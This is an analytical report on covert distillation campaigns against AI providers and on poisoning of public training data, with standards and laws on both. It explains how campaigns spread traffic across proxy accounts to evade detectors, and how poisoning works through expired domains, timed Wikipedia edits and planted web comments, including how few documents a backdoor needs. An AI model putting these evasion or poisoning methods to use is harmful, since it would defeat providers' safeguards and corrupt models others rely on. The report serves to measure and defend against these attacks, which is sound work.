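Unlike outside researchers, providers can see the queries that real attackers send. In early 2025 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026 Google published a threat report on such attacks, and OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China. Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three Chinese companies.

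The US government also reported copying campaigns on 23 April, in the White House memorandum NSTM-4. In it, the science adviser Michael Kratsios described campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", a phrase quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Anthropic alone had reported about 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so the memorandum may partly repeat Anthropic's evidence. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In September three security agencies issued a joint advisory about six companies, and Anthropic published new figures two days later.

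In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounts to theft.

### What Anthropic counted

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the later ones from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Both sets of figures are counts of exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its response. The daily averages below are each period's total divided by its number of days.

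| Company | Reported | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
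| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's July total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The July total is also 80 times DeepSeek's February total, possibly because DeepSeek copied more, because the two periods differed, or because Anthropic got better at detecting copying. Anthropic strengthened its detectors between the two reports.

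An exchange also does not necessarily become a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed its answers off as their own models'. Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training, but Anthropic does not say how many. Z.ai accounted for over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June and used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems.

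Even an exact count of training examples would not show which campaigns did the most harm. In *s1*, training on 1,000 worked solutions produced large gains in mathematics, and the smallest figure in the table is 150 times that. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign", so a careful attacker who took only 1,000 answers might not meet the definition.

### Accounts that look ordinary

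Some campaigns would be hard to spot from one account's traffic because they spread their exchanges across many accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day per account. At Alibaba's peak, by contrast, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 850 each.

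The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong tested on text services classifies a customer only after 1,500 queries. An average account in the Alibaba campaign would have reached that number in two days, and an average account in the Moonshot relay would have needed about nine months. The content of the relay's requests would not have exposed it either, because real customers had written them, and the detectors in MEA-Bench missed nearly all attack traffic of that kind.

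A single request from a copying campaign can look harmless, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. Its example is a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which would be suspicious only if hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of versions of it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. It also watches for large numbers of very similar prompts aimed at one valuable skill, and for requests that try to make Claude write out its reasoning.

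Attackers can hide these patterns too. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the labs bought access from proxy services, which resell it through networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Correctly identifying a proxy account therefore does not show that its user is copying the model.

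### From an account to a company

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans.

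Metadata that identifies an employee is strong evidence if genuine, but the February post doesn't include any for others to check. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence on its own, because AI companies release models so often that some release will usually fit. Reports from other providers are valuable if those providers reached the same conclusion independently.

Shared proxies also make it harder to count each company's exchanges. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning all of its exchanges to Alibaba would have overstated Alibaba's total. Anthropic does not give a margin of error for any of its counts.

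Such records show how quickly attackers react. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The records would also show how quickly Anthropic reacts if they included the date each campaign began and the number of exchanges Claude answered before Anthropic blocked the campaign.

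### The September advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the broadest accusations. The advisory says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. It also lists the source models and the skills copied, such as legal work for DeepSeek, mathematics for Moonshot and customer-service dialogue for Alibaba.

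The agencies make three recommendations to US companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately reach maximum use.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers.
3. Share information among model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access.

The third recommendation addresses a gap, because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them. The second is riskier because it could affect honest customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies suggest moving suspects to weaker models without telling them, and that one warning sign is round-the-clock use. An honest company's automated software can also run this way.

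If a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to copying campaigns, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 4,000 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. About seven in ten of the people receiving worse answers would be honest customers, without having been told. Laboratory tests also suggest that altered answers give little protection unless they become much less useful. The advisory says that the companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

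### Source models that came too late

Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used 12 US models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) confirms the R1 date. The earliest of the eight models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, and three others (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August or September, after the stated period had ended.

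The agencies may be using "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August, so the newer US models could have contributed to some of these versions. The dates in the account of MiniMax also conflict. MiniMax's M2 model came out in October 2025, but the advisory lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, among the models used to improve it. Reading the names broadly would resolve that conflict but would not explain how DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong. The advisory's section on DeepSeek doesn't explain the discrepancy.

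This matters most for the original R1, which caused the alarm. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini", which is not the exact name of any OpenAI product, were available in time to be used in training it. None of these writes out the long reasoning that R1 became known for. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length and was available before R1, is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have trained on US models' answers, but the list is poor evidence that it copied R1's reasoning from them.

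The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, less than 2% of that figure. The objection is much stronger if "cost" means what US companies spent developing the models that produced the answers, but DeepSeek would not have paid that.

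Anthropic's September report does not fully match the advisory either. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected after February targeted its Opus models, and it doesn't mention Fable data in its account of Moonshot. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have had evidence from other sources, such as resold transcripts.

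### Replies and doubts

China's embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the claims groundless and asked the US to stop making them, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). China also threatened "countermeasures" if the US used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). None of these replies addresses the account records.

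DeepSeek answered a related accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages, some containing AI-generated text. That denial is about R1 and does not cover what Anthropic says it saw in 2026.

Chinese officials also defended distillation itself at a meeting in July, calling it standard practice, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against cases of intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The investigation notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that it has legitimate uses. The dispute is over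 permission, and over the false identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic says the proxy services used.

US companies have trained on competitors' outputs too. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The two cases differ because Kimi K2.5 is an open model. GPT-oss-20b, one of the models the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling, is also open, and OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt it.

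The accusers have a commercial interest, as Tom's Hardware points out, because cheap open models threaten companies that have spent heavily on closed ones. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argues that Chinese progress doesn't show that those restrictions have failed, because the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. These interests don't make the counts false, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence of how much the copying helped, which the argument about chips depends on.

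### How much a rival gained

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the Chinese companies' work. The scale shows that the companies thought the data was worth collecting, but it doesn't show how much the data improved their models. In laboratory experiments, training on thousands of extra answers sometimes didn't improve a model at all, and a small amount of written reasoning sometimes led to a large improvement.

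Anthropic comes closer to giving evidence that distillation works. It says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve skills such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if its training data contained little on those subjects. Anthropic's report gives no scores, starting models or numbers of examples for either claim, so readers cannot tell how much the distilled models improved.

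The Reuters investigation is useful because it does not rely on the providers' records. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents describe researchers using US models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the process. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, though some of the uses may have been permitted. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

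Anthropic could test the effect directly by training one copy of an open model on a sample of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, and another on the same number of examples from sources that Alibaba could have used with permission. The difference in performance between the two copies would estimate what Claude's answers added. It would not show how much Qwen improved, because Anthropic does not know which exchanges Alibaba kept, what else Alibaba trained Qwen on, or how good Qwen was beforehand.

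### What would support a detection rate

A detection rate can't be calculated from any of these counts, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. According to the advisory, Alibaba was distilling Claude models in late 2025 and StepFun was doing so by early 2026, but Anthropic named neither company in its February post. Anthropic may have missed the campaigns, or may not have been ready to accuse the companies.

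Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, and $m$ fish appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Anthropic's September report names seven companies and the advisory names six, with five in common. The formula gives an estimate of $7\times6/5=8.4$ companies in all, and the two lists together name eight, which would suggest that almost no companies are missing.

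The estimate is unusable here because the formula assumes that the two lists are independent. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, so a company on its list is more likely to appear on theirs. The advisory also covers only Chinese companies. Two providers could get a better estimate by searching their own traffic separately and then comparing results. Even then, both would tend to find the most conspicuous campaigns, which would make the estimated total too low.

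Staged campaigns would be more reliable. A provider could hire testers to copy its model through ordinary accounts and proxies, without warning the staff who monitor traffic. It could then record how many campaigns the staff caught and how many answers each campaign obtained before it was caught. Even if the staff caught all of 30 campaigns, their true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The testers would also have to adapt as real attackers do. Anthropic describes a lab that sent it more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even if 99% had failed, the lab would have had about 120 techniques that worked.

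Purchased transcripts need a separate test. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on conversations bought from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. SenseTime did not have to send those queries itself, so there may have been no suspicious account to find. A provider could buy a sample of such transcripts, match them to its records, and calculate what share came from accounts it had already flagged.

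A detection rate should also be reported with a false positive rate. Anthropic reports the accounts it banned, but not how many turned out to belong to honest customers. The number of successful appeals would give only a minimum for wrongful bans, since some wrongly banned customers leave without appealing. To calculate the false positive rate, the provider would have to investigate a random sample of flagged accounts and know how many honest accounts it had screened.

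## Poisoning observed in public data and model repositories

Nobody has counted poisoned datasets or models the way providers can count the accounts they ban for copying. Without such a count, a developer cannot tell what share of a detector's alarms are correct. Researchers have measured how easily an attacker could poison public data and searched for signs that anyone has. Companies have also surveyed organisations about whether it has happened to them, and the answers suggest a far higher rate of poisoning than the researchers' searches do.

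### What an attacker could have bought

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, partly because storing the images would cost too much and partly because of copyright. Anyone who downloads such a dataset gets whatever those addresses hold on that day. If the registration of a domain has lapsed, anyone can buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could have controlled in this way. These are five of them:

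| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

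The paper's text gives a slightly different range, 0.02% to 0.79%, for a budget of $1,000. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

An attack can need far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the dataset's captions, so the researchers chose images whose captions already suited the attack, on domains that would cost $1,000 in total. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a second experiment, the attack made an image generator's safety filter classify a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

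The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the purchase. To count them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Developers train on copies of Wikipedia that its operator makes on fixed dates, and a copy keeps any bad edit that volunteers have not yet reverted. The copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a copy. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker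 from poisoning anything close to that share of the encyclopedia.

Attackers can also write on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated planting comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training text. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

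$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments. The same analysis found that advertisements would not work because the crawler does not save their text.

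### Searching for past attacks

The figures above measure only the opportunity for poisoning, though Reese and colleagues call poisoning on this scale "increasingly practical". To find out whether anyone had poisoned the data, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. They found one such domain with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was serving advertisements. A stricter comparison found two more, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the images.

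In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains held at least one altered image by August 2022. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none looked malicious. This is good evidence against a large, crude attack but much weaker evidence against a small one, which may need only a few domains. Even if they had checked 3,000 domains chosen purely at random and found nothing, they could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a malicious share above 0.1%, or about 4,200 domains.

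After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so a downloader can discard any image whose hash doesn't match. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The check stops the attack completely but discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still had their original hash, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

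For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, so that an attacker could not time an edit. If moderators take $\Delta$ hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying takes $T$ hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}=1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 90\%$$

This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Waiting a day before finalizing each copy, and adding trusted moderators' corrections, would catch more of these edits. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

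### Deliberate poison in a web archive

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. The service Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers can forward the crawlers' requests to it. Others run crawler traps, which serve endless pages of generated nonsense to waste a crawler's time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026 for eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material.

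| Source | What it serves | Pages captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Poison Fountain | Plausible text and code with errors | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | Nonsense, from a crawler trap | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own crawler trap | Nonsense | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | – | 0 | 0 |

Only the 14 documents from Poison Fountain were written to mislead a model. Zhang and colleagues collected a sample of 322 documents from the service itself and found that 68% contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic.

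A public pipeline for cleaning source code accepted 93.6% of the service's poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. That pipeline takes its data from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. Three text pipelines accepted between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text, and the filters that removed text did so because of its format, not its errors.

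Some of this material has reached a finished training set. Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents in part of FineWeb, a public dataset built from Common Crawl. The crawls they searched had captured 36 such pages, and FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of them, so they expected to find about one. Poison Fountain started too late to appear in that version of FineWeb.

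The 564 documents are a minimum. A website owner who forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain serves the poison under an ordinary domain name, and the service writes new text for every request, so a search for known passages would miss it. A search of disclosed addresses can also miss many documents. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 documents of generated text, almost eight times the total in the table, from two websites that belong to the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. No Reddit post in the study had disclosed these two sites.

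This is direct evidence that deliberate poison reaches public archives, but nobody has shown that it changed a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the documents, and Poison Fountain's errors are meant to make models worse in general, without a trigger that an investigator could test.

### Cases that resemble poisoning

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda, according to a study summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a citation may show only that the chatbot found the page through search. If so, removing the site from the search results would solve the problem. That would not work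 for text learned in training, which would remain in the model's parameters.

An evaluator could test whether the false claims come from retrieved pages or from training by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the claims disappear, they probably came from retrieved pages. If they remain, the model may have learned them in training, though possibly from other sites that repeat them. Comparing versions of the model trained before and after the pages appeared would help rule out those other sites.

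Malware in a model file is also easy to confuse with a poisoned model. Some file formats can carry a program that runs when someone loads the model. Such a program can steal passwords even if the model's parameters are sound. A malware scanner can find the program without testing how the model behaves, but it would not detect a backdoor in the parameters.

Attacks with ordinary malicious code are well documented. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which covers the security company's own investigations and other companies' findings, describes at least 19 software packages that imitated programming tools and made AI assistants hand over access keys, and a compromised extension for a popular code editor that collected passwords and keys. Sophos says that attacks on AI development tools are happening now, while most other AI-related threats are still emerging or theoretical. Counting attacks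 with ordinary malicious code as poisoning would greatly inflate the base rate of poisoning.

Scanning a public repository for backdoors would be a more direct way to estimate that rate, but the scanner's own errors get in the way. If a scanner catches a share $t$ of poisoned models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, and it flags a share $q$ of the whole repository, the estimated share of poisoned models is

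$$\hat\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

A scan with Microsoft's scanner could produce suspects worth investigating, but not a usable estimate of how many models are poisoned. The scanner had a detection rate of 88% in its laboratory test, but the test could not rule out a false positive rate of up to about 21%. The estimate is sensitive to much smaller rates. If a scanner with the same detection rate flagged 100 of 10,000 models, the estimate would be about 114 poisoned models if it never flagged a clean one, 11 if its false positive rate were 0.9%, and zero if that rate were 1%.

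### Organisations that say they were poisoned

Surveys give much higher figures. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 information-security staff in the UK and US said their organisation had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. The polling company Censuswide carried out the survey for IO, which sells compliance software and has a commercial interest in the result.

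In its press release, IO describes the 26% as victims of hackers who corrupted the data that trains AI systems. In the printed survey question, IO asked only which types of incident the business had experienced. A respondent who had seen a chatbot repeat a false web page, or had found errors in a company database, might reasonably have chosen "data poisoning".

The other answers also give reason for caution. Fewer respondents reported ransomware (19%) than poisoning, although a victim of ransomware is almost certain to notice it. 71% of respondents, or about 2,100 of the 3,001, said their organisation had been fined for a data breach or a breach of data-protection rules within the year, which seems far too many. Some respondents may have answered carelessly or misunderstood the questions.

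Cisco (2025) surveyed 8,000 security and business leaders in 30 markets. Respondents did not know who had commissioned the survey, and Cisco did not know who they were. In its list of AI-related incidents that companies had experienced, Cisco gives 38% for "data poisoning attempts", which may include attempts that failed. It is unclear whether the 38% refers to all companies or only to those that reported some AI-related incident. In the second case, if half the companies had reported an incident, the figure would be 19% of all companies.

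Many respondents may have had no way of knowing. In the same survey, Cisco found that 41% lacked mature controls on the data used to train AI models. ISACA reports in *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* that 35% of European organisations could not say whether they had suffered an attack that used AI. That question was not about poisoning, which is usually harder to notice, especially for an organisation that buys its models from a provider and never sees the training data. These surveys are better evidence of how worried security staff are than of how often poisoning happens.

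### Rare, or rarely noticed

The small number of confirmed cases could mean that poisoning is rare, or that it is fairly common but hard to detect. Sophos found that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods, and a criminal who can steal a password has little reason to plant documents and wait months for somebody to train on them. But if 100 poisoned models were in use and each had an independent 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that none had been discovered would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

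Better records could help distinguish between these explanations. Maintainers of image datasets could regularly repeat the search by Carlini and colleagues, using hashes to find changed images and registration records to find domains with new owners. Neither check is enough alone, because most changes are harmless and domains often change owners. Investigators would then have to examine the images that met both conditions.

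Researchers can use Wikipedia's edit history to check whether attackers timed their edits to appear in past copies of the site. If they did, edits that moderators later reverted would be unusually common shortly before each article was copied. A normal rate of reverted edits at those times would be evidence that this attack is rare, at least among edits that moderators eventually caught.

Dated snapshots of web data let researchers see what a crawler stored, even after the page has changed. Zhang and colleagues traced the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to a Common Crawl capture because the timestamps matched to the second. Operators of commercial crawlers publish neither what they fetch nor what they keep, so outsiders cannot do the same for most commercial models. The developers of those models could keep such records privately and search them whenever someone discloses a new source of poison.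 They could also add harmless marked documents to their incoming data and count how many their monitoring finds. A search that finds no poison is much stronger evidence that the data is clean if the same method finds 90% of the marked documents than if it finds 5%.

Some incident registers would need stricter entries to be useful. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, summarises press coverage of a security company's survey and does not describe an attack on a particular model. A useful entry on poisoning would identify the affected data or model, record whether anyone had reproduced the planted behaviour, and distinguish training data from retrieved pages and malicious code. It would also include how the poison was found and how long it had been there. Calculating a rate from such entries would also require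 the number of datasets and models that people had checked without finding poisoning.

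## What standards, laws and developers' reports ask to be measured

The main documents on AI security name model extraction and data poisoning as attacks, and some require controls against them. But they leave the threshold that those controls must meet to the company or to a standard that is still in draft. Without a set threshold, an outsider cannot fail a system on the basis of a measurement.

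Three of these documents are catalogues: the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST; ATLAS, in which the US non-profit MITRE collects attack techniques and incidents; and lists of common weaknesses from OWASP, a software-security foundation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that requires controls. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a more specialised European standard, in draft, written to support the EU's AI Act. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance, according to IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026).

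| Document | Names copying and poisoning | Requires controls | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | No | None |
| MITRE ATLAS and OWASP lists | Yes | No | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | No, it is guidance | None that binds |
| ETSI standard | Poisoning and "reverse engineering" | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Poisoning and "confidentiality attacks" | Yes, for high-risk systems | None |
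| Draft European standard | Yes | Yes, once adopted | Acceptance criteria, in draft |

### Catalogues of attacks

NIST's taxonomy gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction, NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, which lets companies describe the same kind of incident in the same terms. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. Model extraction also applies to generative models, according to the text, but the index lists it only under predictive AI, so a developer who used the index as a checklist for a chatbot would miss it.

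Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detectors of suspicious queries. They also point out that differential privacy does not protect against model extraction. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much a model reveals about whether any one record was in its training data. A parameter called ε sets that limit. A developer can therefore report a value of ε backed by a proof, but a low ε is no evidence that the model is hard to copy, because the proof covers only the privacy of the training data.

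The taxonomy's list of public benchmarks covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and several aspects of trustworthiness, but includes none specifically for extraction or poisoning. Elsewhere, the taxonomy mentions TrojAI, the government programme that scored backdoor scanners on hidden models. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers cannot compare one another's results because reliable benchmarks are lacking. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and to report what it makes worse as well as what it improves. Choosing between a defence that stops more copying and one that does less harm to honest users' answers requires deciding how to weigh the two effects.

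MITRE's catalogue has entries for poisoning training data and for extracting a model through its query interface, and suggests countermeasures such as limiting queries. It also records incidents, including one in which somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. Like other incident registers, the catalogue cannot show how often such attacks happen.

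OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications has an entry for data and model poisoning. The 2023 list had a separate entry for model theft, but the 2025 list puts model copying under "unbounded consumption", along with heavy use that runs up a provider's costs. A company that compared only the headings might wrongly conclude that copying had become less of a concern.

### Controls without a pass mark

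ETSI requires ("shall") a developer who offers an interface to outside customers to apply controls against attacks through it. Its example is a limit on the rate of access, which makes reverse engineering harder, but it doesn't specify the limit, which could be 1,000 queries a day or a million. ETSI recommends ("should") but does not require checking whether a model's answers let users reverse engineer its non-public parts.

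The requirements on poisoning are easier to audit. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where public training data came from and how they obtained and used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. An auditor could draw 500 training documents at random and count how many have both the source and the collection time on record. If 480 do, the traceability rate is 96%. This rate would show how well the developer could search its data after somebody disclosed a poisoned page, but it wouldn't measure how much poison the developer can find unaided.

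ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A buyer can use a hash to check that nobody has altered a file since its release, but a model that was backdoored during training will still have a valid hash. Buyers must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, but evaluations that measure only ordinary accuracy would not expose a backdoor.

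Under the ETSI standard, operators choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk, so two companies could comply while accepting very different chances of theft. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave its national members until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing compliance.

ISO/IEC 27090 came out in October 2026. According to IsecT, it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning and model stealing, and spends about a page on each, describing its consequences, detection and mitigation. IsecT also notes that the standard largely disregards threats from insiders. This is a significant gap, because the backdoors that are hardest to detect come from whoever runs the training.

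### What the EU requires

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five things:

1. Data poisoning.
2. Model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training.
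3. Adversarial examples, another name for adversarial inputs.
4. Confidentiality attacks.
5. Flaws in the model.

The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them.

Model extraction is hard to fit under the article, because copying a model does not alter the original. It can qualify only as a confidentiality attack, a term the Act does not define. CEN and CENELEC's draft standard defines the term to include model extraction, and to cover information about "proprietary system behaviour" as well as parameters and training data. A provider could argue that this includes copying a skill from a model's answers. NIST's narrower definition would exclude such copying because it covers only architecture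 and parameters.

The definitions of poisoning differ too. ETSI's covers malicious data in training datasets, while the draft's also covers data that a system retrieves while running. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web page it just looked up, a company could count that as a poisoning attack under the draft's definition but not under ETSI's. Incident figures collected under the two definitions would not be comparable.

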